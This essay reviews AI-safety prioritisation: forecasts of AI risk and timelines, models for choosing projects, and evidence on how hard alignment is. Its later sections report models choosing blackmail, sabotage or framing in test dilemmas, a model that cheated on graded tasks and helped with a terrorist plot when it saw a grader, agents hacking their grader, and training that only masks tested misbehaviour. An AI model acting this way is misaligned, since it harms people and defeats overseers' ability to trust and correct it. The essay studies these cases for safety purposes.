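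Much of the gap was about the longer term. The groups gave median probabilities of 88% and 90% that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while some concerned participants thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the group might not favour such arguments in general, since anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why the future will be different.

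### Later forecasting work

A second project produced better questions, but none were decisive. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions about events that might signal danger. Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answers would change their estimates of extinction risk. The new questions about events before 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. But the best question overall, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, provided only about 6% of the information that a perfect prediction of extinction would.

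Outsiders could trust one side's estimates if it had a clearly better record. The institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, provides a comparison. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had not materially changed either side's views. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Both sides had underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and domain experts gave 24.6%. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk.

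The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts each explained about half of the total variation. There is therefore plenty of scope both for cruxes, which disagreement between people can produce, and for research, which is valuable because individuals are uncertain.

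The panel's forecasts may turn out too cautious as well. In July 2025, AI achieved a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, domain experts in the 2022 tournament had given that result an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time the panel answered an earlier question again, on AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating questions can show whether experts converge as evidence arrives.

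### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to find the beliefs behind different risk estimates. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

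Experts who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. Of those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight (how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and self-preservation, correlated at −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, which would produce the same pattern. When Field gave participants a short passage to read, their views hardly changed, although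 a few minutes' reading is a mild test. The 2023 sceptics are harder to explain this way, because they spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could summarise the other side's arguments well, yet their median estimate remained near 0.1%.

The sample was also narrow. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and most of the ten or so safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

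### From risk estimates to projects

Field and Rosenberg's team both studied beliefs about risk, but neither asked participants to choose between projects. A belief that explains why one person fears AI more than another may not affect which projects either would fund. For example, one of the 2023 sceptics thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both risks were far too high.

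People can also agree on the risk of catastrophe and prefer opposite projects. Suppose two funders, Ana and Ben, both put the risk at 20%. Ana assigns 18 of those 20 points to worlds where transformative AI comes soon and 2 to worlds where it comes late, while Ben does the reverse. If the two projects in the earlier example do good only in worlds otherwise headed for catastrophe, Ana should weight the "soon" case at 90% and Ben should weight it at 10%. Ana then values fast safety work at 3.7 units and training at 1.2, while Ben values them at 1.3 and 2.8. A sceptic who put the total risk at 0.12% but divided it as Ana does would rank the projects as she does.

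The groups in the 2023 study expected the risk to fall at different times. For a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the concerned group gave a median of 35% for the years before 2100 and only a few per cent for the nine centuries after. The sceptics gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the rest of the millennium. Timing therefore helps to explain why the groups' estimates for 2100 differ. It could also change how they rank projects, since a sceptic who worries mainly about later centuries has more reason to favour slow investments such as training. Other causes of disagreement may not affect the ranking. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides the premises behind views of AI risk into definitions, facts, causes and moral values. Two people who define "catastrophe"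 differently will report different risks even if they expect the same events and would fund the same work.

The conditional forecasts are also easy to misuse when choosing projects. The concerned group's median risk was 9% if an enforced international agreement halted AI development for at least six months by 2030, and about 22% if it did not. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered what each event would reveal about the world, and a world that could agree on a pause would probably be more careful in other ways, so the difference does not mean that a pause would itself reduce risk by about 13 points. A funder considering a campaign for a pause needs to know how much the pause itself would achieve and how much the campaign would raise the chance of a pause.

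A belief with no bearing on someone's risk estimate can still determine what they fund. For example, whether the United States will require tests before deployment can be a crux for two funders. One who gives the law an 80% chance may train people to carry out the tests, because the law will probably pass without further help. Another who gives it a 10% chance may prefer to campaign for it, because testers will have little work otherwise.

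## Timelines: how soon transformative AI arrives

A person's timelines are the probabilities they give to different arrival dates for transformative AI, or for a defined milestone on the way to it. In the invented example of fast safety work and training, the ranking of the two projects reversed when the probability of "soon" passed 40%. Real forecasts differ enough to fall on both sides of such a threshold. But a ranking also depends on leverage, which is the good that a unit of effort does if a particular scenario happens. People with the same timelines can still disagree about leverage.

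### Current forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director and most aggressive forecaster, had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic.

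Others are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of the same milestone at somewhat under 50% for 2027. Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026) mostly adopts the dates of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The philosopher Toby Ord explains a much later median in *Broad Timelines* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He gave the same median in a July interview with Wiblin, but could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its expert panel about timelines in April and May.

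| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Summit respondents | AI able to do over 90% of the jobs of 2025, including physical ones | Median 50% date of 2033 |
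| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the speed of science | Median of 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Expert panel | AI that beats top professionals at nearly all tasks in every desk job, for at most five times the cost | 80% by 2100; if so, median of 2050 |

Differing definitions explain part of the spread in forecasts, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years. AI could automate research years before robots replace builders, and one Summit respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. The panel's milestone also requires most of the panel to agree that it has happened.

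Forecasts that shift this fast are hard to plan around. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, under even the group's most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers from METR's study.

Some newer evidence supports later dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own data, on a measure similar to METR's, showed only a small increase in the pace of progress. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that in real work inside OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had implied.

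The record of past forecasts supports expecting transformative AI sooner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it, superforecasters most of all. The main exception was company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic. The expert panel may be repeating the mistake. Its median member expected the best AI of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. These underestimates are a good reason to expect transformative AI before 2050, but a much weaker reason to settle on 2027.

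### The same dates with opposite rankings

Levin shows how much leverage matters with the example of someone who can enter policy work in January 2027 or spend two years on a master's degree first. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If they plan around a single date, the end of 2033, the two options are equally good, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

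Levin replaces the single date with Greenblatt's rough estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Levin then assigns work before 2029 three times the leverage of work in 2029–2036. The table uses these figures but omits the years after 2036, when the degree makes no difference.

| Years | Work now, equal leverage | Master's first, equal leverage | Work now, early work counts triple | Master's first, early work counts triple |
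|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 63 | 90 | 63 |

With the same dates, the degree is slightly better if early and late work count equally, and much worse if early work counts triple. It stops being the better choice once work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as later work. Levin took the figure of 3 from a loosely related question in a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving's staff, and warns that it may be totally wrong, but it would have to be far too high for this degree to be the better choice. A degree that doubled someone's effectiveness would score 90 and tie.

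### How long projects take to pay off

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss several projects whose value depends on when transformative AI arrives. Their examples, and others common in the field, can be roughly sorted on that basis.

| Does most good if transformative AI arrives | Projects |
|---|---|
| Within a couple of years | Policy work inside frontier developers; detailed plans that use existing safety techniques |
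| At almost any date | US government policy |
| In the 2030s or later | Policy in China and in middle powers; a Chinese AI safety community; support for candidates for junior political office; outreach to students; building one's own skills and reputation |

A slow project still has value even if it might finish too late. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. For someone who puts that chance at 70%, the book keeps only 30%, but it still beats the best quick project if it would be four times as good before the discount. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

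Some supporters of a pause in AI development argue that a good project should hardly depend on timelines. They say a campaign for a pause makes sense whether the danger is two years away or ten, and does some good along the way. They complain that people abandon projects that would have the most effect in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster but worse. But even a pause campaign has to choose whom to lobby, and that choice depends on timelines. If the crucial decisions come before January 2029, the campaign has to persuade the present US administration. If they come later, it might do better to focus on the next one.

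### Arguments for acting on early dates

The most common argument for prioritizing early-arrival scenarios is neglectedness. If transformative AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on safety, so each person's work matters more. If it arrives late, governments and other funders will probably have joined in. The best objection is that this argument applies to the world as a whole, while an individual funder adds to what the AI safety field already does. Ord thinks governments and academics should prepare much more for early arrival, but he suspects the field already focuses on it so heavily that it underrates work needing five years or more. Nobody has measured how the field divides its effort between early and late arrival, so his view of the field remains an impression.

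Early scenarios are also easier to predict. People working on them know which companies will probably build the systems, roughly how the systems will work and who will be in office. People planning for 2035 have to allow for different leading companies, a stronger Chinese chip industry or a new kind of AI. Nine years before Ord's essay, there were no large language models. However, someone who thinks the current US administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI may expect more from policy work after 2028, even though they don't know who will be in office then.

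Option value is a further argument for doing the urgent work now and the slow work later. People who prepare for transformative AI in 2028 can change their plans in 2029 if it hasn't arrived, but people who prepare for 2040 get no second chance if it arrives sooner. This argument is persuasive for work that people can postpone without loss, such as a study that takes six months whenever it starts, but it fails for work that needs many years in a row. Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to pledge part of their income to charity, took 17 years to pass 10,000 members. Starting in 2020 with a larger budget would probably not have produced the same result by 2026.

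### Arguments for acting on late dates

The case for slow projects is that some useful work takes years. Movements grow through people recruiting other people, students become senior officials only after years in junior posts, and some international agreements need several rounds of negotiation. If transformative AI arrives late, those who started early will have a large lead. But all of this work may achieve nothing if transformative AI arrives before it is finished. AI systems may also soon do in weeks research that takes people a decade, which would remove much of the advantage of starting that research now.

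Resources also grow over time. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be about 2 to 6 times as large after 8 years and 6 to 56 times as large after 18. But if others spend more on AI safety too, the best opportunities may be gone by then, and movements can also shrink or drift from their aims.

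In card games, "playing to your outs" means that a losing player assumes the cards they need will turn up, because otherwise they lose whatever they do. Similarly, people who think humanity is almost certainly doomed if AI arrives soon may do better to plan for a late arrival, where they have a chance. People who expect things to go well can use the same logic to justify planning for an unusually early arrival, since they think most of the danger lies there.

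Both can be right under a simple model in which a project multiplies the odds of avoiding catastrophe by 1.1, whatever those odds are. The project then raises the chance of success most when that chance is near 50%, and very little when success or failure is almost certain. The chances below are invented.

| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if AI comes early | Gain from the project | Chance if AI comes late | Gain from the project |
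|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 5% | 0.5 points | 40% | 2.3 points |
| Optimist | 60% | 2.3 points | 97% | 0.3 points |

The pessimist has about five times as much leverage if AI comes late, and the optimist has about eight times as much if it comes early, so they could plan for different decades even if their timelines were identical. But the pessimist's conclusion leaves out the possibility of a pause, which would turn an early arrival into a late one. People can only campaign for a pause before AI arrives, so a pessimist who wants humanity to have more time may have the strongest reason of all to work on something urgent.

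### MacAskill and Taylor's model

These arguments mostly concern how much a project can reduce risk. MacAskill and Taylor point out that the benefit also depends on what humanity gets if it survives. They separate two kinds of work:

- Reducing takeover risk: reduction in the chance of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover
- Improving the future: increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

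MacAskill and Taylor then compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably be responsible, and governments will have done little to prepare. If it happens in 2035, the United States will probably still lead, but China might, and society will have had nearly a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. They also expect takeoff to be slower the later it begins.

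They simplify the value of a future without AI takeover to the chance of reaching something close to the best possible future, which requires four things to go right. Each of Taylor's estimates in the table below assumes that everything above it has gone well.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a world run by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% |
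| Having enough people in power with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Avoiding serious failures in how people reflect on their values or reconcile them | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

For 2027 the multiplication is:

0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21

Taylor values a future without takeover at 0.21 if transformative AI arrives in 2027 and 0.27 if it arrives in 2035, which is 1.29 times as much. MacAskill is far more pessimistic about people's values, and his totals are only 0.044 and 0.068, but their ratio is similar, at 1.54. The published total for 2045 is 0.14, but Taylor's four estimates for that year multiply to about 0.16. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

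Suppose a researcher could reduce the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario. They would have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the chance there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately meet this condition. They doubt that funders do, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. With more time, funders could build up organisations, and might eventually pay for large numbers of human-level AI workers that people can still control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to concentrate on dates nearer 2035.

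That advice deliberately leaves out the probability of each date. A funder who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should halve the thresholds, to 0.65 and 0.77 points, and could then prefer projects for 2027 even if they reduced risk somewhat less. A funder who thinks 2035 is twice as likely should double the thresholds. Forecasters' probabilities for 2027 differ by much more than a factor of 1.5, so timelines probably matter more in this comparison than the difference in value.

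MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour focusing on arrival dates around 2045 for work that improves the future, such as preventing AI-enabled human takeover. Humanity is more likely to avoid AI takeover if it has longer to prepare, so these improvements are less likely to be wasted. They are unsure whether people could achieve bigger improvements by then. The field would understand the problems better, but it might have lost its close connections to the leading developers, especially if governments or China had taken the lead. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines*, who wants most people to focus on early dates, called this case for later dates the most appealing counterargument, but tentatively disagreed that work on improving the future has more leverage later.

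MacAskill and Taylor have little confidence in their own numbers. Taylor calls several of the estimates "illegible guesses", and both say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made 2027 the most valuable date. They first expected later dates to be better, but changed their minds when they considered how much more influence China might have. The result also depends on their standard of value. Someone content with any future in which humanity survives and avoids disaster would see little difference between 0.97 and 0.96, and most of 2035's advantage would disappear.

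### What the Summit respondents' dates predict

The Summit survey gives some evidence that people's timelines and priorities are connected. Respondents who saw at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2032 leaned towards spending more on work to address misaligned AI takeover, while those with later timelines leaned substantially towards spending less. This fits MacAskill and Taylor's view that work on AI takeover has the most leverage over the next two to ten years, although the survey did not ask respondents whether their timelines were the reason for their priorities.

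Another possible explanation is that people who expect AI soon are more worried about it in general. They did tend to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation between dates and risk was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, a correlation this weak could be due to chance. General worry therefore probably explains only a small part of the split. The split may also reflect something the survey didn't record. For instance, respondents with early dates may have known more people who work on misaligned AI.

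### Whether early arrival makes slow research worthless

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that a theory needing twenty years of human work can be worth funding even if transformative AI is two years away, because people could ask AI systems to complete the unfinished theory. Without such a starting point, they would have to rely much more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks the argument applies best to subjects such as decision theory, which have no immediate use, and less to research on current models, which might be useful soon anyway.

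The argument is stronger now than when Nesov made it. In November 2026, Mother Jones reported, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, made with the company's model Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So AI can finish some theoretical work that humans began long ago. But nobody has a test comparable to proof checking for whether a theory of alignment describes the real danger, and a misaligned AI might finish such a theory in a way that looked convincing but was wrong.

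One reader of Nesov's essay doubted that frontier developers would have their AI systems work on theories that company leaders don't respect. Another replied that outside researchers could use publicly available models instead, since several companies sell access to nearly the best ones. That may change if companies keep their strongest systems for their own research, and during very rapid progress even a 90-day-old model could be far behind.

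The most serious objection is that even if a half-finished theory is better than nothing, the same researchers could be monitoring today's models or working on policy. One critic guessed that if transformative AI arrives early, slow research is only about a tenth as useful, even after allowing for help from AI. If that is right, a theory project would have to be more than ten times as useful as the alternatives without that reduction to be the better choice, and few are.

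Nesov's argument therefore supports a particular kind of slow research. If AI will do most of the work, people should concentrate on stating the problems precisely and finding ways to check the answers, and postpone engineering that AI will soon make easy. The argument gives much weaker support to projects that are slow because they depend on people. AI may be able to finish a proof, but it can't give a junior official ten years of experience or make people trust a new movement.

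## How hard alignment is

People who expect transformative AI in the same year can still disagree about whether safety research will be ready for it. Much of that disagreement is about how hard alignment is, which involves at least four separate questions:

- Do current training methods produce well-behaved models?
- Will those methods still work on far more capable models?
- Can developers detect a failure before it does serious harm?
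- If a failure does cause harm, will people get a second try?

Many researchers have become more positive about current models. Language models learn mostly from human writing and seem to pick up a good understanding of human values from it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what a median human would want after the same reflection. But Hubinger is very worried about future models.

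Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who is also positive about current models, quit a safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). Garriga-Alonso expects people to get many tries at alignment because no single model should suddenly gain a decisive advantage, given that new models need enormous capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been smooth. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fears there will be too little time to learn from failures. People who agree about today's models could therefore still disagree about whether the field needs another alignment researcher.

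### Why extra research is worth most at middling difficulty

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the field will do 10,000 researcher-years of alignment work before dangerous AI arrives, and that a funder could pay for 1,000 more. The extra work prevents a catastrophe only if alignment needs between 10,000 and 11,000 researcher-years. If it needs less, the field solves it without the extra work, and if it needs more, even the larger effort doesn't finish in time.

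Nobody knows how much work alignment needs. Each row of the table describes someone with a different median guess. Each person's uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, with about 68% confidence that the true figure is within a factor of about three of their guess. The last column shows the gain from a slowdown that doubles the time available, and so the work done.

| Median guess, in researcher-years | Chance the field finishes anyway | Gain from 1,000 extra researcher-years | Gain from doubling the time |
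|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 0.41 points | 1.81 points |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 3.30 points | 22.64 points |
| 100,000 | 2.3% | 0.49 points | 5.83 points |

The person in the middle row values the extra research seven or eight times as much as the other two do. That person also values more time the most, but the advantage of more time over extra research keeps growing as alignment gets harder. If a campaign for the slowdown costs the same as the research, the person in the top row should prefer the campaign only if its chance of success is above about 23%, and the person in the bottom row only if it is above about 8%.

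Research that doesn't finish may still produce evidence that alignment is hard, and that evidence could help a campaign for a slowdown. The model leaves out this benefit.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic planned its research around the same uncertainty. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios:

- **Optimistic:** existing methods are already largely sufficient. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and Constitutional AI, which uses a model's own judgements under written principles. The main dangers are then misuse, automation and shifts in international power, and Anthropic might move some of its effort to helping policymakers with them.
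- **Intermediate:** catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic's job is to find safe training methods and spread them. At the easier end, it could keep improving methods like Constitutional AI. At the harder end, its best bet would be interpretability.
- **Pessimistic:** nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job is to collect the evidence and raise the alarm. If the problem is only close to unsolvable, the world might halt AI progress while researchers work on it.

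Anthropic aimed mainly at the intermediate scenario, where it thought research would have the most impact. It also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. It therefore decided to act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

By 2026 Anthropic's leader, Amodei, had concluded that researchers also needed more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei thinks one or two extra years of alignment work before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Current models show the behaviour that researchers need to study, whereas models in 2023 were too weak for a slowdown to have made much sense. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly in the belief that people can build AI safely. Anthropic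 would stop if it came to believe otherwise. It has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, 2026).

This is still the intermediate scenario, but with less time. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if they aren't. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei mostly asserts that good choices can make the risks very small. Anthropic also warned in 2023 that the pessimistic scenario could look like the optimistic one until late, which would make the promise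 to stop hard to rely on.

### What the 2026 experiments found

The best evidence that alignment training can affect behavior in situations its examples don't cover comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it chose the unethical option in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

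| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI gives ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test but achieved the same result with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model that learned from them also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why, the rate rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories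 about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

A perfect score on such a test can be misleading, though. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. They conclude that training on the test is risky because it suppresses the tested behavior without doing much about misalignment in general.

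Other teams have seen good behaviour spread. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and humility to a model's usual reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* (2026). Chloe Li's team trained two models on documents explaining their intended values before training them on examples of good behaviour. The rate of harmful actions fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in the other, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* (2026). Li's team has not tested whether the gains survive reinforcement learning.

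Anthropic's interpretability team is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow settings. This is compatible with Kutasov's results, because Kutasov's team tried many datasets and highlighted the ones that worked surprisingly well, whereas Lindsey describes how such attempts often turn out.

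An experiment from August gives an example of narrow generalisation. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports that the resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to help by telling it that they would grade the answer and making the grader clearly visible.

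An optimist can point out that the bad training didn't change the model's ethics in ordinary situations. A pessimist can reply that the effects of good training might be just as narrow, so that a model behaves well in conversation but ruthlessly whenever it thinks it is being scored. By contrast, when Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in an earlier experiment, it became malicious in general. Some people took this as good news, since good behaviour might spread just as widely. Together, the two experiments show that researchers can't yet predict how widely the effects of training will spread.

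All these results also come from models that people can still supervise. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. Most tests are like showing it a new fork of a familiar design, whereas training a chatbot and hoping it can safely run the world is more like showing the network a two-pronged wooden fork from a strange angle. Kutasov and colleagues go further than most in their tests, but they don't test an AI more capable than its supervisors, and they call the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem".

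### From hard alignment to a halt

MIRI's researchers think the world should not wait for better evidence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Companies may soon build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks.
2. Current methods do not reliably give AI the aims its developers intend.
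3. Far harder problems will probably appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure.
4. Researchers are unlikely to solve these problems before superintelligence arrives.
5. Even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.
6. Only a halt reduces the risk enough.

Governments should therefore stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

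The forecasts in the previous section cover the first premise. On the second premise, Scher and colleagues point out that automated training sets a model's billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can write a goal into them by hand. Users can still trick models into ignoring their rules, and models cheat on tasks and lie despite their developers' efforts. Kutasov's results weaken this premise, since Anthropic greatly reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour, though it did so after seeing the failure. The attack on Hugging Face is more recent evidence for MIRI's side. Amodei notes that the OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He adds that similar but milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

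The third premise matters most, because without it developers could learn from their mistakes. Garriga-Alonso replies that progress is too smooth for one failure to be final. That fairly described the years when people did nearly all the research, but METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic makes it less reassuring. If AI speeds up AI research, a company could go from a model capable of limited damage to one capable of catastrophic damage before it understands the first model's faults. However, faster progress alone doesn't establish that a failure would be irreversible.

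Scher and colleagues defend the fourth premise by arguing that developers have not yet solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models. This argument would be weaker if AI could do much of the remaining research, but whether it could is a separate dispute.

The fifth premise is about how much risk to accept, and people can reject it without thinking alignment is easy. In January, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut an estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer treats this as a sign of growing optimism, but 8% is only slightly below the 10% that MIRI's researchers call unacceptable. They note that the nuclear industry guards against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Amodei objects to treating the risk as fixed, because developers'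 choices can reduce it, and also weighs the downsides of stopping, including lost medical progress and the danger that authoritarian states build AI first.

The claim that only a halt is enough depends on how much alignment work remains. Slower AI progress could be enough if researchers need one or two more years, but not if they need twenty. Scher and colleagues add that regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either, so a licensing system wouldn't solve the problem. They want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research. They also say a halt would reduce misuse and mass unemployment, so someone who thinks alignment is easy could still support it. The section on the United States and China discusses whether governments could agree on a halt and enforce it.

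### Correcting faults as they appear

A competing plan accepts that researchers won't fully understand alignment in time, but expects them to cope anyway. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) compares it to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and audit it with many different methods. If they find a sign of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, fix the problem and try again. Once a model passes, they release it but continue to monitor it. The plan is for early human-level AI and rests on four premises:

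- Developers can detect dangerous misalignment before it does irreversible harm.
- Ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model.
- Existing methods can align such a model, at least under good conditions.
- Researchers won't soon have a theory that predicts whether a training attempt will work.

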